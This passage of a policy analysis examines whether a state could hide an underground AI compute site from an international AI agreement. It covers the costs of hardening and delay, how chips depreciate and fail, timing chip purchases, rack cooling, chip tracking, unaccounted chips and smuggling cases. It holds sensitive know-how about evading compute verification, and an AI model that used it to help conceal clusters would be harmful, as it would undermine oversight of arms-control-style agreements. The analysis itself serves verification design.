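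Construction prices for surface data centers have also risen a lot. In Turner & Townsend's 2025 survey, 47% of respondents said tender prices in their region had risen by 6 to 15% over the past year, and another 21% reported larger increases. According to Al Bayan, the next edition found that construction costs per watt had risen by 13% in a year in Europe and North America. A 13% increase on $10 million of construction is $1.3 million, the same as the entire premium for hardening in the low case.

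The same edition notes that larger projects don't always cost less per watt, because shortages of labour and equipment can cancel the savings. Eighty-one percent of respondents described the supply of skilled workers as moderately or severely limited, with mechanical and electrical trades in particular demand. A secret project would need the same electricians but could hire only trusted ones, so its fit-out may be as likely to overrun as its tunnels.

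### One shell, several generations of chips

The table covers one shell and one set of computers, but the shell lasts much longer. In Carnegie Endowment's model, the owner replaces the chips every four years over a twelve-year life cycle. Three sets of computers at $20 million each would cost $60 million per MW, and ordinary construction would bring the total to $70 million. Hardening would add 2% to that total in the low case and 23% in the high case, compared with 4% and 53% for a single set.

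This simple sum ignores interest. Epoch AI includes it by using a capital recovery factor, which is the fraction of the purchase price that the owner has to earn each year to recover the money with interest over the equipment's life. For an interest rate r and a life of n years:

capital recovery factor = r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Epoch AI uses annual cost rates of 0.24 for servers and network equipment and 0.13 for the facility. At these rates, the surface site's computers cost $4.8 million per MW per year and its construction costs $1.3 million, for a total of $6.1 million. Hardening adds $0.2 million a year (3%) in the low case and $2.1 million (34%) in the high case.

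A cavern can last much longer than an ordinary data center, which lowers its annual cost, but that cost can't fall below the interest on the money. At 6% interest and a life of 50 years, the factor is 0.063, so the $6 million excavation in the high case would cost about $0.4 million a year instead of $0.8 million.

The power and cooling equipment will also age sooner than the rock. A new generation of chips may need new pipes and pumps. According to Turner & Townsend, the mechanical share of construction costs rises from 22% to 33% when builders change from air cooling to liquid cooling. Space is less likely to be a problem, because newer racks are denser and will leave room to spare in the old halls. An owner who planned for several refreshes would probably make the tunnels wide enough to bring in large equipment later.

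The useful life of the computers affects annual cost more than hardening does. For a surface site with 1 GW of IT power, Epoch AI's model gives an annual cost of about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven, a difference of $6 million per MW of IT power. The high-case hardening premium is about $2.7 million in the same unit.

The state can spread the shell's cost over several generations of chips only if it can get new ones. If an agreement cut off the supply after the first set, the shell's whole cost would fall on that set, and the premium would return to 4% to 53%.

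The annual cost of hardening can be compared with the cost of war insurance. The Carnegie Endowment models the effect of a war on data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and assumes that war insurance costs 0.5% of capital cost per year in a short conflict and 1% in a long one. For a $3 billion site, this is $15 million to $30 million a year. Hardening the example site costs about $17 million a year in the low case and a little over $200 million in the high case, so light protection costs about as much as insuring an unprotected site. But insurance only pays out money, and a state breaking an agreement might not be able to buy replacement chips at any price.

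### What a year of delay costs a company

Building underground also takes longer. Carnegie Endowment's model estimates what a delay costs the owner of a 100 MW site in the United States, which it values at roughly $10 billion over its life cycle. The losses below are from Carnegie's full report.

| Delay | Loss in value | Share of the site's value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $178 million | 1.8% |
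| 6 months | $353 million | 3.5% |
| 1 year | $543 million | 5.4% |
| 18 months | $877 million | 8.8% |

In the model, a one-year delay costs the owner $543 million, much less than a year's revenue. The site earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity, or more than $2 billion a year at that rate. The loss is smaller because the delay postpones this revenue instead of removing it. The site still runs for twelve years, and the owner also pays for the chips later. The loss is mainly the time value of money, for which the model uses a rate of about 6% a year after inflation. Discounting $10 billion by one year at 6% gives a loss of $566 million, close to the model's figure.

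Several other assumptions matter:

- The site uses Nvidia's GB200 chips, which earn $10 an hour at first and less as newer chips come out.
- Customers use 70% of the capacity on average.
- Each new set of chips is about as profitable as the one before.
- At the end of the twelve years, the site is still worth eight times its average annual earnings before interest, tax and depreciation.

The third of these is especially uncertain. The Carnegie Endowment bases it on two trends, more computing per watt and fewer dollars per unit of computing, which roughly cancel out in the data. An error of a few percentage points in either trend would change the conclusion considerably. The result is just as sensitive to revenue, and 5% more revenue would raise the site's value by about 8.5%. The model also discounts year by year, so losses don't rise smoothly with the length of the delay. On the table's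 figures, four delays of three months would cost $712 million, compared with $543 million for a single delay of a year.

Subject to these limits, the delay from building underground costs more than the hardening in the low case and less in the high case. The hardening premium for the example site is $130 million in the low case, less than the cost of a three-month delay. In the high case it is $1.6 billion, about the cost of a three-year delay at a 6% discount rate. An underground site takes between six months and a little over two years longer to build than a surface one. A six-month delay costs $353 million, as shown in the table, and a two-year delay costs about $1.1 billion at a 6% discount rate.

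A company building underground would lose roughly $0.5 billion to $2.7 billion in total, and would have little reason to accept this unless it expected an attack. But the larger figure is only about a quarter of the site's assumed $10 billion value, so a hardened site could still make money under the model's revenue assumptions.

### What a state loses instead

The commercial figure measures delayed rental income, which a hidden cluster doesn't earn, so it doesn't directly measure what a state evading an agreement would lose. The Carnegie Endowment does treat chips that a company uses itself as if they earned a market rent, but the market for computing would be very different if an agreement had capped training or restricted chip sales.

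If the state doesn't need its cluster by a particular date, $543 million a year probably overstates the cost of delay, because its financial loss is mostly the interest on what it has already spent. The Carnegie Endowment notes that chips usually arrive at the end of construction, so a delay may leave little money idle. For the example site, everything except the computers costs $1.1 billion in the low case and $2.6 billion in the high case. At 6% interest, a year's delay near the end of construction would cost about $70 million to $160 million. If the state had bought its $2 billion of computers before it started digging, the delay would cost another $120 million in interest, and the chips would be a year older.

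The figure could be far too low if the state is racing a rival. The Carnegie Endowment argues that the benefit of getting computing power earlier compounds, because a developer can use better models to build the next ones. A government that expected a decisive military advantage from this would value a year saved at much more than the rent on its chips. It might choose a disguised surface site even if excavation were free.

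Cost alone is unlikely to stop such a government. Hardening the example site would add $130 million to $1.6 billion, which is within the billions that Scher and Thiergart think a state might spend on evading the checks. Each additional year of construction also gives other governments another year to find the site, a risk that the commercial model leaves out. If they found it before the chips arrived, the state could lose the $1.1 billion to $2.6 billion it had spent on construction, but it would still have the computers or the money to buy them.

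## How fast do AI chips lose their value?

The example site's $2 billion of computers would start losing value as soon as the state bought them, at a rate that depends on the kind of value. People call an AI chip obsolete when a newer one goes on sale, when a newer one does much more, when its resale price has collapsed, when it has broken down, or when its owner has written it off in the accounts. These events can be years apart. Nvidia's V100 had a successor within three years. By March 2026, almost eight years after its release, a used V100 cost about $60, but a research team had recently spent a year running language models on 128 of them.

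### A newer chip goes on sale

Nvidia's AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs). *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) dates the V100's generation to 2017, the A100's to 2020 and the H100's to 2022. Blackwell followed in 2024 and Blackwell Ultra in 2025. Successors therefore arrived every two to three years until 2024, and the next came a year later. Teague and colleagues' interval of 12 to 18 months fits this recent pace better than the overall pace since 2017. Nvidia's March 2025 roadmap continues the faster pace, with Rubin planned for 2026, Rubin Ultra for 2027 and Feynman for 2028.

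Other designers release chips about as often. Google launched its Trillium TPU in 2024 and Ironwood in 2025. In September 2025, Huawei announced new versions of its Ascend chip for 2026, 2027 and 2028. AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, has released a new top chip every year since 2023. Its 2025 model is 12% faster than Nvidia's best in 16-bit arithmetic, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues.

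Not every state can buy the newest chip. Under the export rules the United States announced in January 2025, Nvidia's best chip had 23.6 times the performance of the best one it could sell to restricted countries. In December 2025, the US government agreed to let approved foreign customers buy the H200, which reduced the ratio to about 3.5. The H200 is from the same generation as the H100, so these customers were still limited to a variant of a 2022 design when buying from Nvidia. Huawei's Ascend 910C, the best Chinese alternative, is slightly weaker than the H200, and the production capacity of Chinese firms such as Huawei was only about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025.

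A state in that position could not buy a new chip much better than an H100. An AI agreement that stopped chip sales would put all its members in a similar position.

### The newer chip does more

To measure how much each generation improves, Del Sozzo and colleagues collected data on 102 Nvidia data-center GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. They fitted an exponential curve to each measure:

performance = α × e^(βt)

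Here t is the year, α sets the starting level and β sets the rate of growth. The doubling time is ln 2 / β. The speeds are the theoretical maximums for arithmetic on 16-bit numbers, a format widely used in AI training.

| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip | 62% | 1.4 years |
| Speed per watt | 55% | 1.6 years |
| Speed per dollar | 41% | 2.0 years |
| Memory size | 23% | 3.3 years |
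| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.4 years |
| Release price | 15% | 5.0 years |
| Power draw | 5% | 15 years |

The speed of each year's fastest chip grew a little more quickly, doubling every 1.32 years. The doubling time for all the chips falls to about 1.27 years if programs can use sparsity, a feature that saves work when at least half the numbers in a calculation are zero.

Speed per dollar has grown more slowly than speed per chip because newer chips cost more. It has grown by 41% a year, so the cost of replacing an old chip's computing with new hardware falls by about 29% a year, or by half every two years. The 41% figure is less certain than the other growth rates because the team could not find usable release prices for about a third of the chips. Speed per watt has grown by 55% a year, almost as fast as speed per chip. This is close to the 1.6-fold annual improvement that Scher and Thiergart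 cite, so this part of the tunnelling objection holds up.

Other estimates of the annual growth in speed per chip are much lower or much higher. Epoch AI's earlier studies found 36% a year, partly because they covered a wider mix of devices and treated specialised AI circuits separately from general ones. "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, implies 138% a year, but it compares 16-bit arithmetic on a 2016 chip with 4-bit arithmetic on a 2024 one. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed, but designers can't keep doing this for long, because a number needs at least one bit.

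Lower-precision training could still put a state with older chips further behind. Nvidia's 2024 generation was its first with hardware support for 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100 lacks. If a rival learned to train good models in 4 bits, its lead over a state using H100s would be larger than the 16-bit trend suggests.

Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data from its memory, has improved more slowly, taking 3.4 years to double. An old chip falls behind at this slower rate when a program spends most of its time waiting for data. Published speeds also overstate what both old and new chips achieve in practice, because they are based on a clock rate that a chip can hold only briefly before it gets too hot.

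### The resale price falls

Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected second-hand prices from eBay for two older Nvidia chips. The price of the V100 with 16 GB of memory fell 99.4%, from $10,000 at its release in May 2018 to $60 in March 2026. The A100 with 40 GB fell 84.2%, from $12,000 in May 2020 to $1,900. A used H100 cost $18,500, compared with about $30,000 for a new one in Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI could affect the economy.

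Cao and colleagues also fitted a curve to the prices:

price = launch price × e^(−(t/τ)^β)

Here t is the chip's age in months, τ sets how long the decline takes, and any β above 1 means the decline speeds up with age. The fitted β is 2.43 for the V100 and 4.66 for the A100. The curves suggest that after four years the V100 kept a little over a third of its launch price and the A100 almost three quarters.

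These curves are only a rough guide. The team has no prices from the first three to four years, when large cloud companies were still using the chips. For a six-year-old V100, the curve gives about $700, but the team paid $215 in May 2024 and $170 two months later. Bulk discounts may explain the difference, or the price may have dropped sooner than the curve implies.

The team used its V100s to build a working cluster entirely from second-hand parts, including the motherboards and network cards. The cluster cost $32,000 in 2024 and would have cost about $22,000 in March 2026. A new system with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips costs around $600,000.

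Old chips have little memory and slow connections, so the team wrote its own software to split a model across many chips. Each chip holds as little as one layer of the model and passes its result to the next, in a chain of up to 80 chips. The main processors handle the transfers while the GPUs keep calculating. This let the cluster serve Llama 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The team didn't use it to train a large model, which would require much more communication between chips.

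Per dollar of purchase price, the V100s and B200s run the 70-billion-parameter model at nearly the same speed when all the parts of both systems are counted, at about 0.07 and 0.06 tokens per second. Cao and colleagues give the same figure for the B200s but 0.20 for the V100s, because they count only the GPUs in the V100 cluster. The V100s still have a large advantage for a model with 8 billion parameters, at about 10 tokens per second per dollar compared with 0.84 for the B200s.

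They also use much more electricity per token. On power from an average grid, the cluster's carbon emissions per token were about 4 times those of current hardware for the small model and more than 40 times for the large one. The resale price falls partly because of these running costs. A buyer who pays for electricity and can buy newer chips won't pay much for a V100, even if it works perfectly.

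Cheap old chips also matter for enforcement. At published 16-bit speeds, a V100 is about an eighth as fast as an H100, so the team's 128 V100s are equivalent to about 16 H100s. The MIRI draft would require clusters of roughly that size or larger to be monitored, yet the team's cluster cost about as much as one new H100. Nvidia shipped more than 3 million GPUs to data centers in 2023, and Cao and colleagues expect owners to replace many such chips after about three years. An agreement that tracked only new production would miss the retired chips.

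Rental prices show what a chip earns while it's still in demand. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) puts the rental price of a rack with 72 of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs at $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year. That is about $10.50 to $16 per GPU-hour, so the $10 that the Carnegie Endowment assumes for a new GB200 is slightly below that range. The state gives up roughly this much income when it hides chips it could have rented out.

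### The chip breaks

A chip can also wear out. One of the longest records of this comes from Titan, the flagship supercomputer of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee from 2012 to 2018. Its GPUs began to fail in 2016 because a resistor on their circuit boards was corroding, according to the lab's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*. Failures were more common among GPUs that were farther from the cold air or did more work.

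*SSH-Net* (2026), a statistical study that reuses the Titan data, covers 19,319 GPUs over nearly seven years. Of these, 3,093 had their first failure because of corrupted data and another 1,127 because they lost contact with the main processor. Together that is 22% of the GPUs, or a little over 3% a year.

The corrosion product was silver sulfide, which forms when sulfur compounds in the air react with silver. Diesel exhaust can contain such compounds, so an underground site that ran chips in one hall while crews dug another would need to filter its air carefully.

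Modern AI clusters have problems much more often. Meta's 419 interruptions during the Llama 3 training run work out to about 17 a year for every 100 chips. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 30 minutes, which is about the same rate per chip.

But most interruptions don't destroy a chip. *Leto* (2026) distinguishes failures after which training can resume on the same machines from those that require a reset, repair or replacement. In 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures. In a study of a 256-GPU cluster, restarting resolved 73%.

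Many hardware faults occur in parts other than the GPU, such as storage drives. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports that hardware caused 78% of the interruptions in a training job on about 32,000 GPUs, but faulty GPU arithmetic caused only 7.4%. If the same share applied to Meta's interruptions, faulty arithmetic would affect little more than 1% of chips a year. Memory faults and other GPU problems would add to that.

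A closed site would need to keep enough spares for all these faults. IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month in its AI clusters, and *ReviveMoE* (2026) notes that many of the failures required repair by the vendor. A state hiding a cluster couldn't send the parts back, but it could take working parts from broken servers. It could also replace failed drives, cables and power supplies with ordinary ones it bought, which wouldn't use up its stock of AI chips.

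The table shows how many chips the example site would lose if it started with 65,000 H100s and had no spares. The low rate is Titan's average, and the middle rate is an assumption. The high rate assumes that each of Meta's interruptions destroyed a chip, which is far too pessimistic.

| Chips lost per year | Losses in the first year | Still working after four years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2,000 | 89% |
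| 10% | 6,500 | 66% |
| 17% | 11,000 | 47% |

At the low rate, the state could keep the site at full capacity for four years with about 7,800 spare chips. At $30,000 each, they would cost around $230 million, an eighth of what the state paid for the original chips. Cao and colleagues kept 10% extra GPUs for their cluster and tested every used chip under load before installing it. A similar allowance has therefore worked in practice, though only for a year and with very old chips.

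Newer chips aren't necessarily more reliable. One production study that *Leto* cites found 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU on H100s as on A100s, possibly because the H100s had more than twice as much memory.

Operator skill also matters. When Meta trained an earlier model, OPT-175B, the team reportedly spent 56% of training time dealing with failures, whereas the 32,000-GPU job spent 95 to 97% of its time on useful training. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster of several thousand GPUs whose operators cut the daily hardware failure rate from 2% to 0.1%. They fixed recurring faults and kept machines that had previously failed out of large jobs, because these tended to fail again even after repair. A secret project would have to learn much of this with fewer experienced staff and no help from the manufacturer.

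Some faulty chips keep running but return wrong answers. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta attributed six of its interruptions to these silent errors, and that Google estimated one occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini models. Operators of an ageing cluster would have to test for them regularly, since one faulty chip can spoil the work of thousands of others.

### The accounts write the chip off

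Accountants spread the cost of a machine over its useful life, the number of years they expect the owner to use it. If a company spends $2 billion on computers, it records a cost of $333 million a year with a six-year life, or $667 million a year with a three-year life. The company spends the same amount either way, but the longer life makes its early profits look higher.

In 2025, Alphabet depreciated its servers over six years and Meta over five and a half. Amazon shortened the period for some of its servers from six years to five that year, and gave the pace of AI development as a reason. In November 2025, the investor Michael Burry accused large technology companies of using depreciation periods that were too long. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

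Carpinelli and colleagues, economists at the Bank of Italy, summarised both sides in January 2026. Critics worry that new chips make old ones obsolete before owners have earned their money back, and that heat also shortens the chips' lives. If they are right, profits and share prices are too high and could fall sharply once companies admit the true cost.

The three economists think some of these concerns may be overstated, because a new data center earns back its cost in about a year and its owner can later move the old chips to lighter work. A GB200 rack costs about $4.5 million, including its share of the building, and about $0.2 million a year to run. At the rents they quote, a rack would pay for itself in roughly five and a half to eight and a half months if it were in constant use, or eight months to a year at the 70% use that the Carnegie Endowment assumes. This argument depends on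 high rents. The economists take more seriously the worry that owners will have to keep spending most of their cash on replacements.

As a partial test, the table compares resale prices with a six-year useful life and with the 30% annual depreciation in *GATE*. The 30% rate is meant to cover both wear and obsolescence. Epoch AI cites the Titan research for it, although that research is about breakdowns. Still, the rate is close to the 29% annual fall in the cost of replacing a chip's computing power.

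| Chip | Age in March 2026 | Price left | Left at 30% a year | Left with a six-year life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 3 to 4 years | 62% | 24–34% | 33–50% |
| A100, 40 GB | 5 years 10 months | 16% | 12% | 3% |
| V100, 16 GB | 7 years 10 months | 0.6% | 6% | 0% |

For all three chips, the market price was at least as high as the book value based on a six-year life. This is fairly weak evidence against a life of two or three years, because demand for AI computing was unusually strong in early 2026 and a few eBay listings can't show what would happen if a cloud company tried to sell a million H100s at once. Owners retire many chips after about three years, around the time the warranty ends, according to Cao and colleagues. A chip can therefore outlast its first owner's use for it by several years.

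### What matters to a state that wants capability

A government evading an agreement doesn't have to report profits, so the useful life that companies assign to chips in their accounts is irrelevant to it. The resale price matters little, because selling hidden chips could reveal that they existed. A falling price helps a government that is still buying, if it can find sellers whose chips nobody tracks.

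The release of a better chip matters only if a rival can buy it and the state cannot. In that case, the most important measure is computing per watt, because power and cooling limit the size of a hidden site and make it easier to detect. Computing per dollar matters less to a government prepared to spend billions. With chips one year newer, a rival gets about 55% more computing from each megawatt. The state could make up the difference with more old chips, but it would need a larger cavern, more electricity and more cooling.

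Of the five kinds of obsolescence, only breakdowns reduce the amount of computing the site can do. They matter most if the agreement has cut off the supply of new chips, because every replacement must then come from the original stockpile. At Titan's breakdown rate, the state can plan for these losses. If an unexpected defect appeared in the fourth or fifth year, as one did at Titan, the state might run out of spares.

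Better software helps the state because it lets the chips it already has do more, while new hardware helps only those who buy it. Studies that *GATE* cites find that the computing needed to reach a given result halves every 9 to 16 months. If the hidden project could keep up with new methods, the amount of work its chips could do would multiply by 1.7 to 2.5 each year, a gain far larger than its losses from breakdowns.

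Rivals would benefit from the same software. If they also kept replacing their chips, the hidden cluster's computing per megawatt would fall by about a third each year relative to theirs.

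## Can a state dig first and buy the chips last?

That relative decline begins when the state buys its chips, and a state that digs first can wait until the fit-out to buy them. Buying last removes the ageing that the tunnelling objection depends on. But it doesn't give the site more electricity, and the state still needs a seller willing and able to supply the chips in the fourth year.

### Four years in storage

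A short formula gives the performance of stored chips relative to new ones:

relative performance = 2^(−T/d)

Here T is the number of years in storage and d is the doubling time in years. The table applies the formula to the example site's four years, using the doubling times that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for Nvidia's data-center chips.

| Measure | Doubling time | Left after four years | Times behind |
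|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, all chips, using sparsity | 1.27 years | 11% | 8.9 |
| Speed, fastest chip of each year | 1.32 years | 12% | 8.2 |
| Speed, all chips | 1.43 years | 14% | 7.0 |
| Speed per watt | 1.57 years | 17% | 5.8 |
| Speed per dollar | 2.0 years | 25% | 4.0 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.4 years | 44% | 2.3 |

Accelerators bought when digging starts are 7 to 9 times behind the newest ones, chip for chip, by the time the site opens. Those bought on opening day (T = 0) are not behind. In the fast case, where the whole build takes about two years, chips bought at the start would be only 2.6 to 3 times behind.

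A state with a fixed 100 MW should look at speed per watt instead. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) measured this for whole sites, using data on 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 and fitting trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they opened. Performance per watt, including networking and cooling, improved by a factor of 1.34 a year, or 3.2 over four years, much less than the 5.8 in the table. Part of the difference is probably due to the periods covered. The site data end before Nvidia's Blackwell chips were widely used, while the chip data go back to 2007 and include a big jump in 2017, when Nvidia added circuits specialised for AI. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* now estimates that AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year, which compounds to 3.8 over four years. The 6.5-fold penalty in the original objection therefore looks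 too high for a site with a fixed power supply, and three to six is a fairer range.

The state would have to buy the chips somewhat before opening day, because clusters can take weeks or months to start running after the hardware arrives, according to Epoch AI. If the state brought in all its computers at the start of an 8-to-12-month finishing stage, they would be behind by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7 at opening.

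The formula also treats chip improvement as smooth, when it comes in jumps with each new release. Suppose a four-year dig started in mid-2024, when the H100 and H200 were the best Nvidia chips in wide use. By mid-2028, four newer versions will have come out if Nvidia keeps to its roadmap. A state that ordered a month before one of these releases would be a full generation behind within weeks, so it would do well to plan its fit-out around the roadmap.

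Waiting also saves money. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of the AI chips sold has risen by about 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. After four years at the central rate, the example site's $2 billion would buy 4.9 times as much computing as at the start, or the original amount would cost about $400 million. A government therefore needs a strong reason to spend the $2 billion at the start, most likely a fear that it won't be able to buy chips later.

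### The site's power stays the same

New chips make a finished site faster, but they have to run on the power and cooling that its builders planned for. Meanwhile, companies have made their largest sites much bigger. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, or about 39 over four years. A hall that gets new chips but keeps the same power improves only as fast as performance per watt, by a factor of 3.2 over the same period. The leading site's performance lead over the hall is therefore about 12 times larger than when digging began, even though the hall's chips are new.

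This gap equals the growth in the leading site's power, because both sites can buy the same chips and gains in efficiency cancel out. Dividing annual growth in performance (2.5) by annual growth in efficiency (1.34) implies that power grew by a factor of about 1.87 a year. Pilz and colleagues fitted power directly and got 2.0, which would make the four-year gap a factor of 16.

Growth has since been faster. Epoch AI finds that the largest site's power has been doubling every 10 months since mid-2024.

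| Trend | Leading site's power after four years | Computing per watt | Leading site's computing | Refreshed hall's computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 12 times | 3.2 times | 39 times | 3.2 times |
| Since mid-2024 | 28 times | 3.8 times | 107 times | 3.8 times |

The second row is hard to believe as a forecast. Colossus 2 had 946 MW of IT power in mid-2026, and 28 times that is about 26 GW, more than the Three Gorges Dam can generate. Pilz and colleagues projected that a leading site would need 9 GW in 2030, seven or eight times the total power of Colossus 2, and doubted that companies could find even that much in one place. They expect companies to spread training runs over several locations, which would slow the growth of single sites but not of the computing that a rival can use.

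Surface sites have the same problem if their owners stop building, but a company can put up more buildings next door, while a state building underground has to dig. If one site's crews dug at the pace of the finished caverns, 10,000 to 15,000 cubic metres a month, they could make room for about 70 to 105 MW of dense racks each year, or 280 to 420 MW over four more years. This would be a large extension, but capacity would grow by roughly the same amount each year, while the leading sites have grown by doubling.

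These trends come from years when companies could build as much as they could pay for. A treaty that stopped them from building would also keep the gap from growing.

### Racks that nobody has built yet

A hall designed in the first year has to house computers that will not exist until the fourth, and power per rack is rising quickly. A full rack of four H100 servers, with eight chips each, draws about 40 kW. Nvidia announced in March 2025 that a Rubin Ultra rack, due in 2027, would draw 600 kW. The table assumes that the example site has 80 MW of IT power. Its Vera Rubin figure is calculated from Foxconn's rack count for a 1 GW site, after subtracting power for cooling and losses.

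| Rack | Chip generation | Power per rack | Racks in 80 MW | Cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 32 chips | 2022 | 40 kW | 2,000 | Air |
| GB200, 72 chips | 2024 | 120 kW | 670 | Mostly liquid |
| Vera Rubin | 2026 | 200–235 kW | 340–400 | Liquid |
| Rubin Ultra (announced) | 2027 | 600 kW | 130 | Liquid |

Air can't cool the newest racks. If the air warms by 15°C, a 40 kW rack needs about 2 cubic metres of it per second, a light breeze across the front of the rack. A 600 kW rack would need 33 cubic metres per second, moving at around 90 km/h. Water that warms by 10°C can remove the 600 kW rack's heat at 14 litres per second. A hall with only fans and air ducts would be nearly useless for chips released a few years later.

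The main pipes are easier to plan because their size depends on the site's total heat, not the type of rack. To remove 80 MW with the same 10°C rise, the pumps must move about 1.9 cubic metres of water per second, whether the heat comes from 2,000 racks or 130. A designer can size the mains in the first year and wait to design the branch pipes for each rack until the state has chosen its chips. The required water temperature may change too. Nvidia says its Vera Rubin racks can run on water at 45°C, which is warm enough that many sites could reject heat to the outside air without chillers.

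Rack weight also matters less when the hall is built on rock. A GB200 rack weighs about 1.4 tonnes, roughly twice as much as a rack of H100 servers, and stands on less than a square metre. That load is a problem for raised floors and upper storeys, but a concrete slab on solid rock can carry it easily, so a designer who expects heavier racks could avoid a two-storey hall. The largest things brought through the tunnel are likely to be transformers and cooling machines, not racks.

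Electrical equipment is harder to leave until last, because large transformers can take years to arrive. The state can order the transformers early, since the choice depends on the site's total power, and buy the cables and converters inside the hall later. Nvidia plans to power racks with 800-volt direct current from 2027, while today's racks take alternating current, so a hall fully wired in 2025 might need new wiring before its first chip refresh.

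A hall designed early would usually have too much floor space. If the state used the spare space for more transformers, pumps and racks, a hall dug for 100 MW of 40 kW racks could hold nearly 300 MW of 120 kW racks. The state would need to supply three times the electricity and remove three times the heat, but it would have to dig much less new rock. This would reduce the twelvefold gap by a factor of three.

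None of these changes forces a state to buy its chips early. Nvidia published its 2027 design about two years ahead, and the example site's fit-out begins only in the last year of the build. Excavation fixes the hall's width and height, the size of the tunnels and the routes for pipes and cables, but a cautious designer can oversize all of these at moderate cost.

### If an agreement stops the sales

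Buying the chips last works only if the state can still get them. The tracking system that Koopmanschap and Barten describe would cut off the supply. The parties would follow each new chip through testing, packaging and installation, presume that any transfer outside the system was forbidden, and halt production at any factory they couldn't track.

The system depends on a narrow supply chain. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips. A state could not make up the shortfall with a secret factory, because a plant for leading AI chips is currently too large and complex to hide.

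The earlier tracking started, the longer the state would have to store its chips.

| Untracked supply ends | Time in storage | Times behind at opening |
|---|---|---|
| After the site opens | None | Not behind |
| End of year 3 | 1 year | 1.6–1.7 |
| End of year 2 | 2 years | 2.6–3.0 |
| End of year 1 | 3 years | 4.3–5.1 |
| When digging starts | 4 years | 7–9 |

These figures assume that other states keep getting newer chips for their monitored sites.

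A state would probably have warning of the deadline. Scher and colleagues propose to introduce their agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, because past arms control worked that way. The stages make the agreement easier to negotiate, but they also give time to buy chips to a government that plans to cheat. It could buy its $2 billion of computers early as insurance. If untracked chips stayed on sale after all, it would have paid several times what the same hardware cost later.

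### How many chips could go missing

Tracking covers new chips, but for existing ones an agreement has to rely on declarations, sales records and searches. Koopmanschap and Barten reported in July 2026 that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million went to Chinese buyers and 3.36 million to a mixed group labelled "Other". They expect that much of this remainder is also traceable, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, and they treat that number as a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster.

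The pair call them chips, but the figures are probably in H100-equivalents. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected an error of about a million H100-equivalents, which it said was around 5% of its total. That implies a total near 20 million H100-equivalents. The number of physical chips would be lower, because one new chip can count as several H100s. The error had also inflated the "Other" group, so if the July figures predate the correction, that group is closer to 2.4 million.

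A chip with no named owner in this count is not necessarily hidden. According to Epoch AI, the "Other" owners include dozens of smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, firms that buy their own computers, and national laboratories. An inspector could ask most of them about their chips. An inspector who knows a chip's owner may still not know where it is, because Epoch AI doesn't track which country each company keeps its chips in. The figure of a million is a judgement about how far a careful search would get, and nobody has done one yet.

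Still, a small part of it would be enough. The example site needs 65,000 to 100,000 H100s, so a million H100-equivalents would fill 10 to 15 such sites. For this reason, Scher and colleagues argue that the absolute number of unmonitored chips matters, not their share of the world's stock. New production will soon far exceed today's stock, but the old chips will still be able to run a banned training job.

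Smuggling gives some idea of how well supply controls work. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (90% confidence interval 290,000 to 1.6 million), despite US export controls. The central figure is about 3% of the world's stock and enough for seven to ten example sites. Some of these chips may be among the million that Koopmanschap and Barten could not account for, so adding the two figures could count some chips twice.

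Most of the known sellers dealt in small lots. One told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and at that rate 65,000 chips would take more than 200 orders. But a single large scheme can supply a whole site. American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers through a front company. Epoch AI estimates that these servers held roughly 80,000 chips, equivalent to 141,000 H100s. The charges are unproven, and in the indictment prosecutors explicitly allege only that $510 million of servers reached China.

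Those controls are also weaker than the proposed tracking would be. Reselling the chips isn't illegal inside China, and no one follows each chip to its final building. A buyer under an agreement would also risk being exposed through its dealer. When investigators catch a smuggler who has made many deliveries, they can often reconstruct the earlier ones, so the stockpile could be discovered years later, while the state was still digging.

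A state could also stockpile chips legally before an agreement took effect. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that a US rule of January 2026 could permit exports of up to a million chips to China, none more powerful than Nvidia's H200 or AMD's MI325X. Legal purchases leave invoices, which the other parties could compare with the state's declaration. The chips would also be outdated when the state bought them, because the best chip the rule excludes has about 3.5 times the H200's performance. After four years in storage, an H200 would have roughly 1/25 to 1/30 of the newest chip's performance.

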